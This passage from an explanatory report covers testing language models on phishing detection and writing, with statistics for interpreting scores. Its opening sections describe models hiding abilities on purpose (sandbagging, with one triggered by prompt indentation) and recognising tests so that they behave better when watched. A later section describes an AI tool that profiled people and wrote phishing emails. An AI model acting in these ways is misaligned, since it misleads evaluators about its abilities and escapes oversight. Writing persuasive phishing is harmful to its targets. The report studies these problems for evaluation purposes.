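All these experiments are limited because the researchers caused the underperformance themselves. A model that underperformed deliberately without being set up to do so might resist training, or do well only on tasks it recognised as training. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't hide an ability reliably unless someone had trained them to, but they offer no firm assurance. In an ordinary phishing test, a poor prompt is a much more likely cause of a low score than deliberate underperformance.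 Training on a few good examples can correct for both.

### Models that recognise a test

The trigger in Oak was the layout of the list of tools in its prompt. Oak underperformed with the usual indentation of four spaces and performed at its full ability with two. No tester using the standard layout would have seen that ability. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each without any password.

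Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Because the model was asked directly, the result shows that it could recognise tests but doesn't show whether it thinks about them unprompted.

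Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that in about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor, the model remarked, unprompted, that it might be in a test. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true share of conversations in which it did so may be higher. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising a possible test. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models may be better at recognising tests.

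Recognizing a test could raise or lower a model's phishing score. A model asked to write a scam for an obviously invented person might refuse or make little effort, which would make it look less capable than it is. A model that sees a series of emails from made-up companies might guess that it is taking a phishing test, where far more than 1% of the emails are likely to be phishing, and flag more of them. Its detection rate would then be higher than in real use, and its false positive rate might be too. Nobody running the phishing comparisons described so far appears to have measured this.

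A tester could measure whether recognising a test distorts a model's verdicts by preparing each email twice, once with placeholder names and addresses and once with realistic ones, and asking the same question about both. The realistic addresses must fit the email's label as phishing or legitimate, or they would add misleading evidence. If the model flags more legitimate emails in the placeholder version, it may be reacting to signs of a test, or it may be treating the placeholders as signs of phishing. To help distinguish the two, the tester would need to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether each email seemed to come from a test. Distortion is likely if the verdicts changed on the same emails that the model identified as tests.

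Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is easier but less reliable, and it's impossible when the prompt calls for only a number, as in Heiding and colleagues' larger test.

### An engineered attack and a plain defence

In the other half of their study, Heiding and colleagues measured how well models write phishing emails, and they put far more effort into this than into detection. They recruited 101 people around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know they would be phishing. Each person received one of four kinds of email.

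| Kind of email | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control: adapted from ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Written and sent by an AI tool | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI tool, with people correcting its work | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The published percentages imply these counts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 71% for the fully automated emails, which had a rate of 54%, and from about 4% to 29% for the control group. The automated emails were clearly more effective than the control, but the study is too small to show whether they were better or worse than the experts' emails.

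The AI tool first searched the web for public information about each recipient and compiled a profile, which was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. It then used the profile to write an email. The researchers had compared several models and chosen Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it wrote these emails best. They tested their prompt extensively, and it was more than 2,000 characters long. It drew on the V-Triad and on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, such as people's tendency to defer to authority. They kept the prompt secret for security reasons.

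The detection question, by contrast, was brief, and the only attempt they report to improve it was asking about suspicion. They criticise earlier research for testing detection "without systematic prompt engineering", but much of that criticism also applies to their own larger test.

The experiment therefore compares something close to the best attack the researchers could build with a defence that took little effort. When the defence does badly, as when GPT-4o flagged only 15% of these emails, it's unclear whether detection is harder than writing or whether a better prompt would have closed the gap. Claude's result is more informative because it flagged all of the same emails despite the plain question.

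Even so, Claude had an advantage because the researchers designed the emails to persuade people, and nobody revised them to lower Claude's ratings. An attacker who knew which model was judging the emails might revise them this way, so the rate against such an attacker would probably be lower than 100%.

A fair comparison would give both sides the same resources, such as 20 hours of work and the same number of calls to the model, and test four combinations: plain and engineered writing against plain and engineered detection. Heiding and colleagues tested only engineered writing against plain detection. Their argument that attackers may have the advantage for now is based on the low cost of automated phishing and how long organisations take to adopt new defences, so it doesn't depend on this comparison.

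The experiment also doesn't show how much the engineered prompt contributed, because nobody received emails written by a model with a plain prompt. The control emails were generic spam with no research behind them. The researchers had toned down the wording until email programs accepted it, which may help explain why 12% of recipients clicked when the researchers had expected fewer than 5%.

Their earlier experiment, from 2023, comes closer to isolating the effect. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 43% to 81% for emails made with both GPT-4 and the V-Triad. The ranges overlap slightly, and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the difference suggests that testing with only a plain prompt could seriously understate how much a model can contribute to an attack.

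Heiding and colleagues had about 25 people in each group, far too few to reliably detect a difference between a plain and an engineered prompt. If 40% of people clicked on emails written with the plain prompt and 54% on those written with the engineered one, a study would need almost 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Adding personal details

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied how much information they gave a model about the recipient of a phishing email. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each of them. Two emails used only the name of the workplace. The next two added the person's name and job title, two more added their responsibilities, and the last two added a colleague's name and a shared project.

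The share of responses in which people chose to open the link rose from 31.9% with the least information to 43.0% with the most. Average ratings of how convincing the emails were rose from 57 to 64 out of 100. The two intermediate levels gave similar results, and only the fullest profile clearly increased how often people chose to open the link.

These are survey answers from people who knew the emails were simulated phishing, so they can't be compared with the 54% who actually clicked in Heiding and colleagues' study. People who know an email is fake may judge it more harshly than they would in a busy inbox, or may be more willing to say they'd click because nothing is at stake.

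The rise still helps in interpreting elicitation, because it came from the researchers giving GPT-4o more facts between the first level and the fourth, not from GPT-4o becoming a better writer. In Greenblatt and colleagues' terms, they gave it part of the dictionary. Heiding and colleagues' tool found most of its facts by itself, so its success is better evidence of what an automated system can do with little help. A test of misuse should report whether the system was given the facts or found them itself, since many attackers won't already have a colleague's name and project.

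More information didn't always help either. Participants grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, and one who never wrote lesson plans distrusted an email about them. A tester who supplies more context should check that it is accurate, because a drop in the score may otherwise reflect bad information rather than poor writing.

Francia and colleagues mention a larger trial that measured real clicks, in which Czybik and colleagues sent around 7,700 people emails based on web searches. A trial of that size could measure the effect of a better prompt quite precisely if it varied only the prompt. Francia and colleagues used a model released in 2024, so their results probably understate what 2026 models can write.

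### What rules and safety frameworks require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) contains a direct requirement on elicitation. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

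Developers that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The code mentions prompts, tools, computing time and fine-tuning as ways to do this. Developers must also put in at least as much effort as realistic misusers could, and test the model with the kinds of tools it will have in use.

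A single prompt with no list of signs would clearly not meet this requirement. The requirement applies to tests for severe, large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a company choosing an email filter doesn't have to meet it. The code also doesn't specify a number of prompts or hours, so each developer has to use its own judgement to answer Google DeepMind's open question.

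Some developers had made similar commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' published safety policies, quotes a policy that promises fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, with resources "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in each threat scenario. The reviewers gave this part 75%. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. Without those figures, an outsider can't check whether the company kept its promise.

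*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document the elicitation process and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. For a phishing test, the report would list the number of attempts, the tools and examples used, any training and the hours spent. It should also list every prompt tried, including those that didn't work, because a reviewer who sees only the most successful prompt can't tell how many others were tried.

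*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that elicitation should bring a model's performance close to its maximum, or the tester should know how to estimate that maximum from the results so far. The paper calls the science behind this "nascent".

A tester can take a modest step in that direction by recording the score as the effort increases. Suppose experts judge 20% of a model's emails convincing with a plain prompt, 45% after five hours of work on the prompt, 58% after ten and 61% after twenty. The gains are shrinking, so more work on the prompt would probably add little. If the score had instead reached 75% after twenty hours, it would still be rising quickly, and 75% would not be a reasonable estimate of the limit. Even when the score levels off, the result applies only to the methods tried. Prompting the circuit-broken models in *The Elicitation Game* would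 have produced a flat curve on the programming task, but further training would still have revealed the hidden ability.

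## Working out what the scores support

However much effort goes into the prompt, a score based on a few emails leaves a lot of room for chance. Claude wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in Heiding and colleagues' larger test. If its true false positive rate were *f*, and the emails were independent of each other, the chance of no false alarms would be (1 − *f*)¹⁸. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

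$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 15.3\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. Claude's true rate may be far lower, but 18 emails are too few to show that. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing test results, offers a two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives an upper limit of 18.5% here. Testers should say which version they used.

More legitimate emails lower the bound quickly at first, but it takes thousands to show that false alarms are really rare.

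| Legitimate emails, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single false alarm among the 299 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

The detection rate looks much more certain. Claude caught 353 of 363 phishing emails, which gives a 95% interval from about 95% to 98.5%. But 301 of those emails came from one prompt template and probably resemble each other more than emails from 301 scammers would, so the true uncertainty is larger. Chandrahas recommends repeatedly drawing whole groups of related items at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. The spread of those scores reflects the number of groups as well as the number of emails.

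These intervals also assume that the test emails are a random sample of the mail a reader cares about. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the items in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Claude's false positive rate on those 18 emails is exactly zero. The 15.3% upper limit applies to the wider population of mail like the researchers' own, since the emails came from their inboxes.

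### False alarms when phishing is rare

Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% of emails are phishing, which would be 100 in every 10,000. If a filter catches 97 of those 100, the number of false alarms still depends on what share of the 9,900 legitimate emails it also flags.

| False positive rate | Phishing caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 97 | 1,515 | 6% |
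| 1% | 97 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 10 | 91% |

Someone who receives 40 emails a day would see about six false alarms a day at the highest of these rates, two or three a week at 1%, and roughly one a month at 0.1%. Heiding and colleagues' result for Claude is compatible with all three rates.

The last column is precision. If *π* is the share of emails that are phishing, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

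$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

When *π* is small, raising *T* hardly improves precision. If a filter with a 1% false positive rate caught all 100 phishing emails instead of 97, its precision would rise only from 49% to 50%.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the effect of rarity on web addresses. Besides their balanced set, they gave the models sets of 1,000 links in which 10% or 1% were phishing. They published precision as an average over the two labels, but their other figures allow us to work out the precision for phishing alone. These are the results without examples, using the first of their two samples for the smaller sets:

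| Model | Half phishing | 10% phishing | 1% phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 51% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87% | 45% | 7% |
| Grok-3 | 97% | 70% | 20% |

The models did not get much worse at judging links. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 80 legitimate links in each of the two smaller sets, but it caught 82 phishing links in one and only eight in the other, because that set contained just ten. The figures in the last column are rough because they are based on so few phishing links. In the second sample, the same calculation gives 12%, 9% and 28%.

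The published averages show little of this fall. Nearly every link that GPT-4o called legitimate was legitimate, but only 9% of the links it called phishing were phishing, and averaging the two rates gives 54%. The paper concludes that the models "maintain robust performance" on these sets, which is hard to accept when so many of GPT-4o's alarms are false. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the set with 1% phishing, where a program that never flagged anything would have scored 99%.

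### Comparing two prompts on the same emails

When Eilertsen and colleagues added examples to their basic prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 96 to 92 correct out of 100. Both prompts judged the same emails, so what matters is how many verdicts changed from right to wrong and how many changed the other way. The published totals don't show this. The most favourable case for a real difference is that examples spoiled four verdicts and corrected none:

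| | Right with examples | Wrong with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right without examples | 92 | 4 |
| Wrong without examples | 0 | 4 |

Only the emails on which the prompts disagreed help to show which prompt is better. In the most favourable case, both prompts got the same 92 emails right and the same four wrong, which leaves four disagreements. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all four landing on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05, so even this case falls short. In the least favourable case, the examples turned eight correct verdicts wrong and corrected four, and the p-value is about 0.39.

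This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare language models on Yiddish. For larger numbers, there is an approximation. If *b* emails are right only with one prompt and *c* only with the other,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version. Some papers leave out the −1, which corrects for the fact that counts are whole numbers. With four disagreements, the formula gives 2.25 with the correction and 4.0 without it, so the uncorrected version would wrongly call Claude's fall significant. Chandrahas avoids the problem by using the exact calculation whenever there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

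A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two prompts work equally well. *VeriContest* (2026) makes the same point about two models whose scores on 1,006 programming problems did not differ significantly. If Claude's verdicts changed on 12 emails, the 95% interval for the effect of examples runs from roughly a 3-point gain to an 11-point loss. This interval is too wide to support either using examples or avoiding them.

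Running many comparisons makes a false positive more likely. Excluding Qwen, Eilertsen and colleagues' results contain nine comparisons with and without examples. If examples made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level could be as high as 37%. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring smaller p-values when there are more comparisons. With nine, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on until one fails.

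Large tests need the correction too. Chandrahas applied it to nine models tested on 14,042 general-knowledge questions, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. He had only the total scores, so he couldn't compare the models' answers question by question. A paired test, which does this, might separate more of the models.

### How many emails a comparison needs

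A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, treat 80% as the usual minimum. For two prompts on the same emails, a good approximation of the number needed for 80% power is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where *d* is the share of emails on which only one prompt is right and *δ* is the difference in accuracy.

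| Difference in accuracy | Only one prompt right | Emails needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4% | About 200 |
| 4 points | 8% | About 390 |
| 4 points | 12% | About 590 |
| 2 points | 8% | About 1,570 |

A tester can estimate *d* from a small trial. It is sensible to plan for several hundred emails if a difference of four points would matter, and for well over a thousand if two points would. These numbers apply separately to phishing and legitimate emails, because overall accuracy can hide a rise in one error rate and a fall in the other. Detecting a drop in the false positive rate from 2% to 1% takes about 800 to 2,400 legitimate emails, depending on how many verdicts change in each direction.

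Card and colleagues found that small test sets were common in language research. On one set of 147 items, where the best model already scored 94.5%, an improvement would have had to be at least about 5.3 points to be detected reliably.

They also warn that significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the true difference. With 100 emails, an accuracy difference must be at least six points to be significant, and six is enough only if no verdicts change in the other direction. If the true difference is two points, any significant result in the right direction will be at least three times the true size.

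### A test that separates the influences

Most of the comparisons described so far changed several things at once or used only one source of emails. A small experiment can separate the main influences by testing one model with three prompts (no-list, list and few-shot) on each of two sets of emails, one old and public and the other newly written. The question, answer format and model version stay the same. The tester writes the list and picks the few-shot examples before looking at either set, taking the examples from a third source.

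Suppose each set contains 400 phishing and 400 legitimate emails. Running three prompts on all 1,600 emails takes 4,800 calls to the model, which would cost about $14 to $43 at the prices Heiding and colleagues reported. The scores below are invented.

| Invented results | Old phishing caught | Old legitimate flagged | New phishing caught | New legitimate flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-list | 92% | 4% | 80% | 5% |
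| List | 94% | 10% | 88% | 14% |
| Few-shot | 95% | 4% | 81% | 5% |

With the no-list prompt, the model's detection rate was 12 percentage points lower for new phishing emails than for old ones. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the gap is probably real. The model may have memorised the old emails, or the new ones may be harder to detect. This test can't distinguish between these explanations, but the cut-off comparison with an older model, described earlier, would help.

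The list raised detection of new phishing from 80% to 88%, or 32 emails. If it corrected 48 wrong verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong, McNemar's formula gives 15.0, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the list also made the model flag 14% of new legitimate emails instead of 5%, so it may only have lowered the model's threshold for calling an email phishing. If the model returns ratings, the tester can check this by lowering the threshold for the no-list prompt until it also flags 14% of legitimate emails. If the no-list prompt then also catches 88% of the phishing, lowering the threshold works as well as adding the list. If it catches only 83%, the list helped the model tell the two kinds of email apart.

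Either way, the list would be a poor trade-off in an inbox where 1% of emails are phishing. Among 10,000 emails like the new ones, using it would catch eight more phishing emails but cause about 890 more false alarms.

The list helped more on new phishing (8 points) than on old (2 points), but this is weak evidence that the model had memorised the old emails and had less use for a list. The no-list prompt had missed only 8% of the old phishing, so there was little left to gain. The list removed a quarter of the misses on the old set and two-fifths on the new one, a smaller contrast than the one in points. The list might also describe recent scams better than old ones.

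Examples raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on old phishing emails and 1 point on new ones. If they corrected 22 verdicts on the old emails and made 10 correct ones wrong, McNemar's test with continuity correction gives 3.78, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The two gains differ by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so we can't tell from these results whether examples help more on old emails.

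The list and the examples also make the prompt longer, and length alone might change a model's answers. A fourth prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, such as advice on booking meeting rooms, would test this. The label swap described earlier would help explain any effect of the examples. Another prompt with both the list and the examples would show whether they work better together, though each extra prompt adds comparisons to correct for.

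### What a report must state

Readers can check calculations like these only if the tester publishes enough detail. Official guidance now covers much of that detail. *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators who run automated tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The table compares its advice with what a report on a phishing or AI-text test should contain.

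| Subject | What the report should state | What the international guidance advises |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text, with any list, the examples and their order | Record prompt templates and the effect of each change |
| Model | Exact version, provider, settings and dates of the test | Record version, provider and settings |
| Threshold | Its value and which emails the tester used to choose it | Record scoring settings, and tune on separate data |
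| Items | Source, age, number of each kind and how people labelled them | Document what the test measures and inspect items by hand |
| Contamination | Each check and its result | Consider the risk and keep items private where possible |
| Elicitation | Hours, tools, training and every prompt tried | Record discarded settings and the reasons for the final choice |
| Refusals | How many for each kind of email, and how they affected the score | Look for them in transcripts, and state whether safeguards were on |

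The guidance also calls for confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty, but interpreting results is outside its scope. A phishing test needs a threshold for flagging whenever the model returns ratings instead of labels, and the guidance has no specific advice on choosing one.

As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune the prompt and saving the rest for the final score. With 400 legitimate emails, that would leave only 80 to 120 for the final score. Even if the model flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate would be between 2.5% and 3.7%. The guidance also says that the number of items in a set matters more than the percentage, so a tester can reasonably reverse the proportions and save most of the emails for the final score.

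NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, goes further, advising evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. The agency took comments until March 31, 2026, and does not appear to have published a final version. For a phishing test, the item-level results could be a file with one row per email, giving its source, its label and the model's answer to each prompt. From that file, readers could calculate a single p-value for Claude's four-point fall, instead of the range of 0.125 to 0.39.

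The Princeton researchers also want the draft to require repeated runs. In their own study of AI agents, they ran each task five times because average accuracy doesn't show whether a system always fails on the same tasks. If a model misses the same 40 phishing emails on every run, another check might catch them, but this is much harder if the model misses a different 40 each time.

NIST's rules for describing a model are looser than its advice on testing one. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, includes a basic template that requires information identifying the model but makes evaluation results optional. More specific versions can require those results. If a developer uses the basic template, a buyer who wants a false positive rate may have to ask for it.

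Any report should list refusals separately because the way a tester counts them can change the score. Suppose a model catches 304 of 400 phishing emails, misses 76 and refuses to judge 20. Leaving out the refusals gives a detection rate of 80%, and counting them as misses gives 76%. If the model is part of a filter that holds back any email it refuses to judge, the refusals count as catches and the rate is 81%, but the tester then has to count refusals on legitimate emails as false alarms.
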